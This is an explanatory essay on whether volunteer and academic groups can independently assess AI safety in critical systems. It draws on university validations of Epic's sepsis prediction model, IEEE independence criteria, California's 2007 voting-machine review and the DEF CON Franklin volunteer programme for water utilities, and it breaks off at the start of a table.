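# Can volunteer and academic groups independently assess the safety of AI in critical systems?

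## What independent safety assessment of AI involves

An independent safety assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) is a judgment of whether a system is safe, made by people who did not build it and whom its developer or operator cannot direct. Hospitals, carmakers and water utilities use AI in systems whose failure can injure or kill. Experts disagree about who should assess these systems. Some think academics and volunteers can do it well and mainly lack money. Others would leave it to the companies involved, government or professional assessors.

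The alarm predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that can make organs fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research showing that sepsis accounts for about 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, and that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4 percent rise in mortality. One of the most widely installed alarms, from the health-records company Epic Systems, calculates a risk score from a patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, drugs and nurses' observations, and alerts someone on the ward when the score crosses a threshold.

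Who could check a hospital's AI alarm depends largely on who has access to its data and software. The vendor has the design and the training data, while the hospital has the patients' records and the log of alerts, including those nobody answered. A university team could compare the alarm's scores with patients' outcomes if the hospital provided both, and a regulator with the right powers could order the vendor to produce documents. A volunteer with black-box access, who can only send inputs to the software and see its outputs, could test it on invented patients. A volunteer without that access could still read the published studies.

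### A good model in an unsafe system

Engineers call a system safety-critical if its failure can cause death, injury or serious damage to property or the environment. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus report from the US National Academies, gives examples including ventilators, diagnostic aids, water treatment, train brakes and collision avoidance in cars. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, and a system counts as safe once its risk falls below what society will tolerate in that setting.

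Model-level assessment tests an AI model by itself. For a sepsis model, the usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. External validation measures a model's accuracy on data from a place or period that its builders did not use. System-level assessment tests the model together with the equipment, people and procedures around it, and its results can differ greatly from those of model-level assessment.

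If a model screens 1,000 patients, 30 of whom will develop sepsis, and it flags 60 percent of those 30 and 10 percent of the rest, it produces 18 true alarms and 97 false ones. About five in six alarms send a nurse to a patient who does not have sepsis, and 12 septic patients get no alarm. These proportions are realistic. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Epic's updated model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the cases it flagged were sepsis.

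The effect of an alert also depends on how ward staff respond to it. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) reports that many trainee doctors find sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful, and nurses who have answered several false alarms may be slower to answer the next one. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025), a review, describes a study of another alarm, TREWS, across more than 590,000 patient encounters. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when nobody addressed it. Clinicians chose which alerts to act on, so part of that gap may come from differences between the patients, but the model's accuracy cannot explain it because the same model raised both sets of alerts.

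A model with a higher AUROC can be a worse alarm. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (Singla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a review of eight studies, argues that a model with an AUROC of 0.88 that reliably gives four hours' warning, with few enough false alerts, may serve patients better than one with an AUROC of 0.93 whose alerts come late or amid too much noise.

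Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. By their account, no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet the safety requirements, but some have crashed because the requirements were wrong. In the Boeing 737 crashes that involved the MCAS flight-control software, the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn against defining the system too narrowly, as just the equipment or the algorithm, and leaving out the people.

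The National Academies committee compared an image-recognition model that is right 97 percent of the time with a common baseline for safety-critical systems, one error in a billion. The committee judged that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close that gap. Engineers have to build a system that tolerates a fallible component, for instance by adding radar for when a camera's object recognition fails.

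In many industries, the developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specified use in a specified setting. A safety case for the sepsis alarm would have to name the wards, state how many missed cases and false alarms the hospital will tolerate, and include evidence that someone reads each alert within a set number of minutes, day or night. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) includes three relevant questions about whether the software will do what it should, avoid doing what it should not, and respond as expected under adverse conditions. For the alarm, adverse conditions might include a failure of the laboratory's data feed.

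### Five kinds of assessor

A volunteer group consists of experts who review systems, test them or write guidance without pay for that work, usually in their spare time. An academic group consists of university or teaching-hospital researchers who assess a system as research, funded by their institution or a grant rather than by the company under assessment. Developers and operators, here the vendor and the hospital, check their own systems. Their checks don't meet the definition of independent assessment, but the comparison includes them because they know the system best and some people would rely on them. Government bodies include safety regulators and public testing institutes.

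Finally, professional assessors are nonprofits or companies outside the developer whose paid staff assess AI as their main work. An assessor is called an independent verification organisation (IVO) if a public authority licenses or designates it to check AI against set criteria, and an embedded assessor if an AI company gives it access to internal systems and staff on agreed terms. The field is small. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a nonprofit that has pushed for legislation on IVOs, put the number of evaluation organisations worldwide at a few dozen in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026).

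An assessor who is not paid for a review may still lack independence. Academics usually draw a salary and most volunteers have a day job, even though nobody pays them for the particular review. If a volunteer reviewing a hospital's AI alarm works for the alarm's vendor, the review is hardly independent. Researchers at a teaching hospital who check the hospital's own alarm may have no ties to the vendor, but they work for the hospital that operates it.

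A group that takes no money from AI companies can still have other ties to them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, takes no payment from AI companies, but it disclosed, as NPR reported, that its work with unreleased models and its partly free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. A well-paid contractor can be more independent than a group in that position if someone other than the developer controls the budget.

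### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Software engineers have more exact terms for these ties, taken from IEEE 1012, a standard on verification (checking that developers built what they specified) and validation (checking that the result meets the actual need). IEEE, the engineers' professional association, published the current edition in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025), but the wording here follows the 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005).

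Technical independence means that the reviewers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem and, where practical, use their own test tools. This is meant to catch subtle errors that people close to the design overlook. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation runs the review. The reviewers choose what to examine, how and when, and report their findings without first getting the developers' approval. Financial independence means that the developer does not control the review's budget, so it cannot stop the work by diverting the funds.

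An arrangement can have one of these without the others, and IEEE grades five common ones:

| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical: a separate organisation reviews | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified: reviewers report to the lead contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated: outside reviewers work beside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
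| Internal: the developer's own staff review | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded: the developer's staff check that colleagues follow procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

"Embedded" here means insiders, whereas an embedded assessor at an AI company comes from outside.

The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center was only partly independent of the Space Shuttle programme, whose software it checked. According to the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* (1993), the office reported to the centre's director and not to the programme, so it was managerially independent. But the programme paid for part of its software checking, so it was not financially independent. NASA now asks for technical, managerial and financial independence on its riskiest projects, including human spaceflight. Its *Software Independent Verification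 and Validation* also rules out any conflict of interest between developer and reviewer, even a perceived one.

The US Air Force told the 1993 committee that the further reviewers were from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the developers. The need for expertise also makes it harder to keep the two groups separate. Robin Bloomfield, the safety engineer, told NPR that people who know enough to assess AI have probably crossed paths with those who build it.

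Financial independence is meant to ensure that a review can be finished. Volunteers have no budget for a developer to cut or divert, but losing time to their day jobs can stop a review just as losing funds can.

### Five tests of an effective review

Even when the reviewers are entirely independent, a review of a critical system is effective only to the extent that it passes five tests.

1. It finds real faults. A count of findings will not settle this, because, as IEEE points out, a low count can mean good software or a weak review. For the alarm, a real fault might be a group of patients whose sepsis the model regularly misses.
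2. It covers the system in use, with the software version, threshold and staffing that the ward actually has.
3. It comes in time, and somebody repeats it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, got four business days with an OpenAI model before release, NPR reported, when a voluntary standard for evaluators holds that at least 20 are often necessary. One review is not enough in any case, since a model's performance can decline after deployment as its surroundings change.
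4. The people who must rely on it believe it. Independence does most of its work here.
5. It leads to action. Somebody moves the threshold, repairs the model or switches the alarm off.

A review can do well on some of these and badly on others. A careful university study published two years after the alarm is installed may be correct, and doctors may trust it, but it comes too late to help patients during those two years.

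### How safety regulators oversee critical sectors

Governments assessed safety-critical systems, mostly sector by sector, long before those systems contained AI. A 2025 National Academies report, produced under a contract with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, surveys the arrangements in place at the end of 2024. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration sets rules for robots in workplaces, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for vehicles, and the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices. The European Union has separate regulations for machinery and for medical devices. Technical standards, many of them international, supplement these laws, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles and ISO 14971 for risk management in medical devices.

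The FAA generally gets involved early in the development of a safety system, while NHTSA more often gets involved near the end. Sectors also differ over whether the manufacturer may assess its own product or a third party must do it. Most sectors require the manufacturer or operator to test and re-certify a system after a change. The committee expects machine learning to make this requirement harder to apply, because developers keep updating their models and the conditions of use also change.

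General AI rules now apply alongside sector-specific ones. The EU's AI Act imposes stricter requirements on higher-risk uses. The Biden administration moved towards cross-sector rules with an executive order, which the Trump administration rescinded in 2025. The committee judged that government guidance on AI had improved but could not by itself meet the demands of safety-critical systems.

Medical AI often gives advice to a clinician, who stays responsible for the patient's safety. The National Academies committee called this generally inconsistent with the practice in many safety-critical fields, where the developer should demonstrate compliance before deployment and without counting on a human to step in. A hospital counts on this kind of human intervention when it relies on nurses to catch the sepsis alarm's mistakes.

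The committee wanted manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before broad use, replacing a model in which safety is investigated after accidents. It compared this planning to the work of ethics boards, which review experiments on human subjects in advance. It also proposed a publicly funded, independent oversight body that would publish regular safety analyses, much as testers publish crash results for cars. Companies would have to report crashes and near misses to this body. Experts would keep changing the test scenarios so that developers could not tune a system to pass them. Once the body had found the cause of an incident, the systems already in service would have to get the fix.

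## The case for academic review

Without such a body, the first independent test of Epic's sepsis alarm came from a university. Epic released the model in 2018. By the summer of 2021, about 170 Epic customers, which together had hundreds of hospitals, were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. That June, researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospital used the alarm, published results showing that it performed much worse than Epic had reported.

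Supporters of academic review think this is roughly how it should work. Epic did not choose the target, the timing or the measure, and could not hold back the result. The twelve authors included physicians, nurses and engineers, who knew what sepsis looks like on a ward and in a hospital's records, and they worked where the alarm was running. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* explains that in a later study, the model had already scored every patient during ordinary care, so the researchers only had to pull the data and compare the scores with what happened. An outsider would need months of negotiation to get records like that, if a hospital released them at all.

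Academics also publish their findings, which matters when the only other evaluation is available just to customers. The Michigan researchers complained of "an underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents" behind commercial models. An editorial in the same journal, by authors from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente, argued that hospitals should support data scientists who test such models locally, as they support clinicians who adapt national guidelines to local patients.

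### What the Michigan researchers found

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covered 27,697 adults admitted to Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019, with 38,455 hospitalisations in total. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these hospitalisations, or 7 percent. The model recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes.

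The sepsis model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic's documentation gave 0.76 to 0.83. An AUROC of 0.63 means that, in 100 pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would score the patient with sepsis as higher risk in about 63, compared with 50 by chance. People often misread an AUROC as the share of cases the model catches. *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which supported the research, describes the model as 63 percent effective at detecting sepsis early.

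The share of sepsis cases it caught was far lower, at 33 percent. Michigan's hospital sent an alert when a patient's score reached 6 on a scale of 0 to 100. Scores reached 6 in 6,971 hospitalisations, 18 percent of the total, but the model still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. It caught the other 843, so about one alert in eight (12 percent) was right. A patient picked at random had a 7 percent chance of sepsis, and a patient with an alert had slightly less than twice that chance.

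Staff were already treating most of the 843 patients. Only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly. The alarm therefore flagged about 38 hospitalisations for each patient it might have helped to get antibiotics sooner.

### Epic's objections

Epic disputed the study on several grounds, and the longest version of its statement appears in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*. Epic said the researchers had left out the tuning that should come before real use and had picked a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. It said that in real time the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. It also denied that the model was secret, since customers could see the full formula, its inputs and its accuracy figures.

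The threshold argument is the weakest of these. The AUROC is calculated across all possible thresholds, so choosing a different one would not have changed the 0.63. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but increased the share of missed cases, which was already two-thirds. The hospital's operations committee, not the researchers, had chosen 6 for the wards, from the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. Both sides used the same figure of 183 patients but disagreed about whether it justified nearly 7,000 alerts.

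Epic and the Michigan team had a more fundamental disagreement about what counts as sepsis. Epic built its model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which rely more on signs of inflammation and organ failure. Epic later pointed out that sepsis has no single accepted definition. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, partly agreed, saying in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined onset differently. But hospitals bill in different ways, and clinicians miss some cases of sepsis. A model trained on Epic's definition learns to predict which cases clinicians will recognise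 and when, which in Singh's view is not what a hospital needs.

Later research partly supports each side. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* tested Epic's revised model at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States, against three standard definitions. The AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the definition, for the same scores on the same patients. The choice of definition can therefore change the result by nearly 0.1, which is less than the 2021 gap of at least 0.13. The same paper cites a study that used diagnostic codes and got 0.83 for the original model, the top of Epic's range. When Wong and colleagues ran the original model alongside the new one for their 2026 study of four health systems, it scored between 0.65 and 0.84. Epic's figures were therefore attainable at some hospitals, but a hospital that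 read them in the documentation could not know whether it was one of them until somebody checked.

### Was the model copying the doctors?

A second Michigan group took up Singh's point about timing. If a doctor already suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture or antibiotics, those orders enter the record the model uses, and its score rises. This looks like a successful prediction but gives the doctor no new information.

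*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 77,582 hospitalisations between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. It took the highest score each patient had reached by a certain point, then moved that point earlier. The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, which helps show how ill a patient with an infection is.

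| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before treatment began, the model performed no better than chance. This affects most patients, because in 85 percent of hospitalisations with sepsis, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria.

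Some of the drop occurs because the record holds less data early in a stay, which would make any model do worse. To allow for this, the researchers built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used things like vital signs, nursing scores and past visits. Its performance fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they moved the cut-off to before treatment, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Judging by that comparison, the difficulty of predicting early accounts for a good part of the fall in Epic's performance, perhaps more than half, and reliance on the doctors' behaviour accounts for the rest. Either way, a ward would have gained little from Epic's scores.

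Epic replied, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*, that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and found 44 percent lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner. The mortality figure comes from a before-and-after study. The Mass General Brigham researchers warn that the study identified patients from billing codes and that staff watching for sepsis may record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if care did not improve.

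The evidence on antibiotics is better. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* describes a randomised study by MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, and Case Western Reserve University. The study found faster antibiotics and better outcomes, which Epic publicised. Another group, which Kamran and colleagues cite, saw no improvement in the time to antibiotics. These results need not conflict with the Michigan ones. An alert that arrives after a doctor first suspects the condition can still speed up antibiotics, and whether it does probably depends on who gets the alert and what the ward expects them to do. The favourable study was also academic work, so university researchers were not simply trying to embarrass a vendor.

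### The revised model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, which drew on company documents, reported that Epic now advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it and was adopting a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset. That definition, Sepsis-3, is an international consensus standard based on organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection. Epic also reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders. These changes correspond to the faults the academics had criticized.

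It is less clear that the academics caused these changes. Epic told Becker's, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it began developing the new model in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan paper came out. The company may have known by then what its customers were finding, or it may have been planning an upgrade anyway. Publication did give hospitals a reason to ask for the new version, but many were slow to switch. In August 2025 Epic counted 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, on the revised model and more than 100 organisations still on the original.

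Academics have since tested the revised model several times. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems and found that it had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 and outperformed the original at every site. This time, Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 roughly held up. The Mass General Brigham team applied Kamran and colleagues' method to 198,494 encounters and found that the new model's scores mostly did not just reflect what doctors already suspected. Its accuracy on Sepsis-3 did not fall when the researchers excluded every score that came after an order for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores that came after the first lactate order.

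The same studies found new problems. The model cannot make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and 30 percent of Michigan's sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis in that hour with no count available. To catch 60 percent of cases, one hospital system had to set its threshold at 14 and another at 37, so a threshold that works in one place could be badly wrong in another. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours.

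Wong and colleagues suggested that hospitals silence repeat alerts for a while after each one. A few months later, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found a possible drawback. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the revised model, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when the model was judged in the usual way, by each patient's highest score, which nurses can identify only in hindsight. When each hourly score was judged by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53. Early false alarms are common in patients who later develop sepsis, so silencing the alerts that follow could suppress a useful warning.

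This is a good argument for academic review as a continuing practice. One group used another's method as its test, and a later paper found problems with an earlier paper's recommendation. No single study would have got that far. Still, almost all of this work is about the accuracy of scores. Wong and colleagues say they did not design their study to measure the effect on deaths, and at Mass General Brigham and the Boston hospitals the model ran silently, so no clinician saw its scores. Academics therefore know much more about how the model performs than about how the alarm affects care on the ward.

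### California's voting machines, 2007

The Michigan teams could publish a fault but could not make anyone fix it. California once gave academics much more to work with, though they were reviewing electronic voting machines rather than AI. The Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, wanted to know whether voters could trust the machines.

Under an agreement with Bowen's office, the University of California reviewed voting machines made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. The university could draw specialists from its own campuses, other universities and private companies, according to Government Technology's *California Unveils Details On Top to Bottom Review*. Matt Blaze, one of the researchers, puts their number at 42 in *California voting systems code review now released*. Some read the makers' source code and documents, while others formed "red teams", which attack a system to see whether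 they can break it. David Wagner of Berkeley led the review of source code and documents, and Matt Bishop led the red teams and a check on accessibility for disabled voters, according to Wagner's *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*.

The reviewers had very little time. The review began on 31 May 2007, and Bowen released key findings on 27 July. The UC Santa Barbara red team started on the Sequoia machines on 12 June and had a little more than four weeks. Bishop complained that lack of time was the study's major problem.

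The red teams showed that they could compromise all three systems. According to Bishop's *Overview of Red Team Reports* (2007), they worked without assuming any safeguards that the makers, the state or the counties might have added. The makers called this unrealistic, with some justification, because a machine that a county guards well is harder to attack than one on a laboratory bench. In the terms used for AI, the red teams had assessed something closer to the model than to the whole system. The source code reports, which came out about a week later, answered part of the criticism. Blaze, quoted in Schneier's *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, wrote that the attacks had succeeded because the machines' built-in security did not work properly, and that protecting them in real elections would probably be very hard.

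California then let counties keep using the three makers' machines, but with conditions. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, if a machine crashed, officials had to take it out of service, hand-check every vote cast on it, and reinstall its software from an approved source before using it again. The terms for Hart's machines were somewhat lighter, with no limit on how many a county could use. The state was even stricter with a fourth maker, Election Systems and Software. The California Secretary of State's *Top-to-Bottom Review* lists a withdrawal of approval for the company's InkaVote Plus system on 3 August, red-team and source code reports in October, and a conditional approval the following January.

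Academics can work quickly when someone else removes the obstacles. They published findings within eight weeks of starting, and they had the source code and an official waiting to use the results. The state, rather than the universities, made the agreement, obtained the code and had the legal power to withdraw approval, which makes the review as much an argument for government involvement as for academic independence. The review was also a single effort by people who put other work aside for a couple of months, and it did not have to keep up with software that changes several times a year.

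### Lateness, location and careers

The sepsis researchers had nobody to remove obstacles for them, and they took much longer. The table shows how long after its last patient data each study was published.

| Study | Model | Data ended | Published | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | Original | October 2019 | June 2021 | 20 |
| Kamran and colleagues | Original | December 2020 | February 2024 | 37 |
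| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Revised | March 2025 | February 2026 | 11 |
| Mass General Brigham | Revised | August 2024 | April 2026 | 19 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Revised | October 2024 | June 2026 | 19 |

Evaluations of other alarms have been published after similar delays. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), an independent check of a children's sepsis alarm in two emergency departments, used data up to April 2024 and appeared 18 months later.

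The journal process took only seven months of this delay. The other two and a half years passed before Kamran and colleagues submitted their paper. By the time it was published, Epic had been offering a different model for more than a year and could fairly answer that the study was about the old one. The delay before a study begins is just as serious. The original model had been on sale and in use on patients for about three years when the first Michigan study appeared, and the revised one for more than three years before anyone published a validation across several health systems.

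A hospital with its own academic team can learn the results before the paper is published. The Mass General Brigham researchers ran the model silently before their hospitals decided whether to use it, and could tell their colleagues what they saw. This is probably the best use of an academic team in a critical deployment, although it helps only hospitals that have one.

The results also depend on which hospitals have people who can check the model. Both of the early Michigan studies came from a single university medical centre, where patients tend to be sicker and their outcomes harder to predict. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, published in 2023, which found that the original model did worse where there was more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. The revised model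 shows a similar pattern. It scored 0.82 and 0.85 at the two health systems whose data came only from large referral centres, and 0.90 and 0.92 at the two that included community or safety-net hospitals. Staff at a small hospital who read only the early Michigan studies might therefore underestimate the model. They might also overestimate it, because their hospital may lack the staff or the laboratory speed that the published results depend on, and is unlikely to have anyone who can check.

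Universities build models too. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Duke Health's Sepsis Watch in another health system's emergency departments, and its authors include people from Duke. The test was external validation because the patients were new to the model, but it was not an independent assessment, and a reader who sees only a list of university names could mistake it for one.

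Another worry is that academics win posts and grants largely by publishing, and journals prefer something new. Safety checks on a critical system are often valuable because they repeat the same test on the same ward every few months, usually showing that nothing has changed. Such results are hard to publish and harder to build a reputation on. The sepsis papers fit this worry fairly well. Kamran and colleagues wrote that their aim was to learn about their evaluation method, not to find the best sepsis model. Tuttle and colleagues set out to compare two ways of scoring a model, and the Mass General Brigham team set out to compare three definitions. The hospitals got their checks as part of research into something else. Singh is an author on three of the five studies in the table, which suggests that much of the checking has depended on the interests of a few people.

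Routine checks can catch sudden changes in how often a model raises alerts. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that sepsis alerts from Epic's model jumped when COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled planned surgery. The same model was now assessing a different mix of patients. Researchers from four health systems counted the alerts and published the results in November 2021, more than a year and a half after the jump.

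## The case for volunteer groups

Volunteers do not need a publishable result, and they can go to places that no university team studies. A town whose water plant has two or three employees cannot hire a security engineer, let alone an AI specialist, and few researchers would build a career on studying it. Someone with a good job elsewhere may be willing to help for free. That person has no contract with the plant or its suppliers, and so has little to lose by reporting an unwelcome finding. Such people also seem to be plentiful. When one US programme asked online for cybersecurity experts to help water utilities, so many responded that its co-founder had to shut down the website, according to The Record's *DEF CON volunteers step up to help water sector*. He ended up with 350 names and thought he could have had thousands.

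DEF CON Franklin is the best-documented volunteer programme in critical infrastructure. It is named after the hacker conference where it began and Benjamin Franklin, who created the first volunteer fire department in the United States. The programme's volunteers help with cybersecurity and do not assess AI, so it offers only indirect evidence about whether volunteers can assess AI.

### Volunteers at the waterworks

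DEF CON, the University of Chicago and the National Rural Water Association (NRWA), a nonprofit whose state affiliates serve more than 31,000 utilities, started Franklin, a volunteer cybersecurity program for water utilities, in late 2024. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and over 91 percent of them serve fewer than 10,000 people. The University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy's *Cyber volunteer task force aimed at staving off attacks on water utilities* (2024) lists six utilities in four states for the pilot. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that Franklin had sent 27 volunteers to 21 utilities in seven states by the summer of 2026. It was still working with six utilities, five of them from the pilot, so nearly all the later engagements were short.

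Most of the work was basic. Volunteers showed staff how to replace default passwords and turn on multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password. They mapped networks, because contractors often install equipment and leave without documenting it. They also helped write attack response plans, which almost none of the utilities had. They did some of this on conference calls and some on site. Volunteers usually left after dealing with a particular problem but stayed available by phone.

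The volunteers were well qualified. Every volunteer Franklin sent had at least ten years' experience, and many who signed up were former government workers with security clearances or members of security teams at very large companies. Jake Braun, the co-founder, had to explain to some of them that most utilities needed help with things like passwords.

The evidence that the programme worked comes mostly from the people involved. Chelsie Johnson, the superintendent of public works in Wilder, Idaho, told Cybersecurity Dive that her volunteer had taught her a lot, and she has since shown officials from neighbouring towns how to set up multifactor authentication. This is encouraging, but comparing utilities that had help with similar ones that did not would provide stronger evidence.

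Attacks in July 2026 suggest the volunteers were at least working on the right faults. Hackers with suspected links to Iran targeted water systems in at least a dozen states, including more than 30 systems in Minnesota. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* reports that they went after programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that switch pumps and valves on and off. One expert said most of the affected systems were directly on the internet with no password. In Clayton County, Georgia, water pressure dropped and the water authority told residents to boil their water. A visiting volunteer can easily set a password, but Franklin had reached only about one community water system in 2,400.

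Recruiting volunteers was easier than getting utilities to accept help and then use it. SiliconANGLE's *DEF CON hackers launch Water Watch Center to defend small water utilities* (2026) reports that nearly 450 volunteers were recruited, about 17 times the number that Cybersecurity Dive counted as sent. Braun had expected many utilities to come forward, but operators were wary of outsiders and doubted that China or Iran would care about a small town. The NRWA had to vouch for the volunteers and recruited the first utilities itself.

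Some utilities later dropped out because they were busy with other work, such as replacing lead pipes or dealing with PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Johnson, who supplies about 1,500 people, described her focus as "keeping the water running through town and the toilets flushing."

Free products were less useful than Braun had hoped. In 2025 his team was drawing up a list of free security tools for utilities and welcomed offers from companies such as Dragos. Franklin later examined what security companies were offering the water sector and found most of it useless to small utilities. One offer gave free licences only to utilities that first bought an expensive device. Another was a free monitoring system whose data only an expensive consultant could interpret. Braun called such offers "free like a puppy." A volunteer's review is free in a similar sense, because staff still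 have to find the documents, answer the questions and carry out the repairs.

In August 2026 Franklin announced that it would start using grants to pay five security companies to monitor small utilities' networks, at no charge to the utilities, Cybersecurity Dive reported. When a company's software detects an attack or a weakness, the company will alert the utility and send a report. The utility can then fix the problem or ask for a volunteer. The companies will also pool what they learn at a new Water Watch Center, which the NRWA runs. Volunteers will connect utilities to the service, a step that Braun said had proved one of the most expensive.

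Paid monitoring also has limits. Matt Hartman of the security company Merlin Group told SiliconANGLE that it helps only if it covers the equipment that runs the plant, since tools designed for office networks may miss an attacker who interacts directly with a controller. Someone also has to act on the alerts, and Franklin's staff encountered one utility with two employees, one of whom also ran the town's Fourth of July parade.

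### Applying this to AI

A small hospital that has bought a sepsis alarm may be in much the same position as Wilder, with few specialists and staff who have more urgent things to do. An experienced volunteer could ask whether anyone has checked the alarm's threshold against the hospital's own patients, who reads the alerts at night, and what happens when the laboratory's data feed fails. These questions are the nearest equivalent to checking for default passwords, and the hospital could fix some of the problems they reveal without any research. The hospital would need someone with time to act on the advice, and an organization it trusted to introduce the volunteer, as the NRWA did for the utilities.

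The comparison is weaker beyond such basics. Nobody has to prove that a default password is a bad idea, but someone has to measure how many cases of sepsis an alarm misses. The first Michigan team did this using the records of more than 38,000 hospitalisations. A visiting volunteer could point out that nobody had taken such a measurement, but could not take it during the visit.

Franklin's volunteers were also advisers, working with utilities that had agreed to take part. Someone who helped write a utility's emergency plan is no longer independent enough to judge it. An AI developer that expects criticism may also refuse volunteers access.

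### Guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club

Volunteers can also write guidance that helps people they never meet. The Safety-Critical Systems Club is a British professional network of engineers, academics and regulators. Its working group on autonomous systems published the first version of a guide, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, in January 2019 and the fourth in February 2024.

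The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group* describes the authors as volunteers from industry, government agencies and academia. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2022) names 33 contributors to the third version. Eight worked at universities, three at Thales UK, and others at organisations including BAE Systems, NHS Digital and the British defence laboratory Dstl. They took part as individuals and did not speak for their employers.

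Many of these volunteers therefore worked for organisations that build or buy the kind of system the guide covers. This is mostly an advantage when writing a guide, because the volunteers know what goes wrong in practice, and so many employers are represented that any one of them would find it hard to weaken an objective unnoticed. These ties would matter much more in a review of a particular product.

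The 2022 version has 44 objectives at three levels. The table gives one example from each level and what it might mean for a sepsis alarm.

| Level | Number of objectives | Example | Possible meaning for a sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
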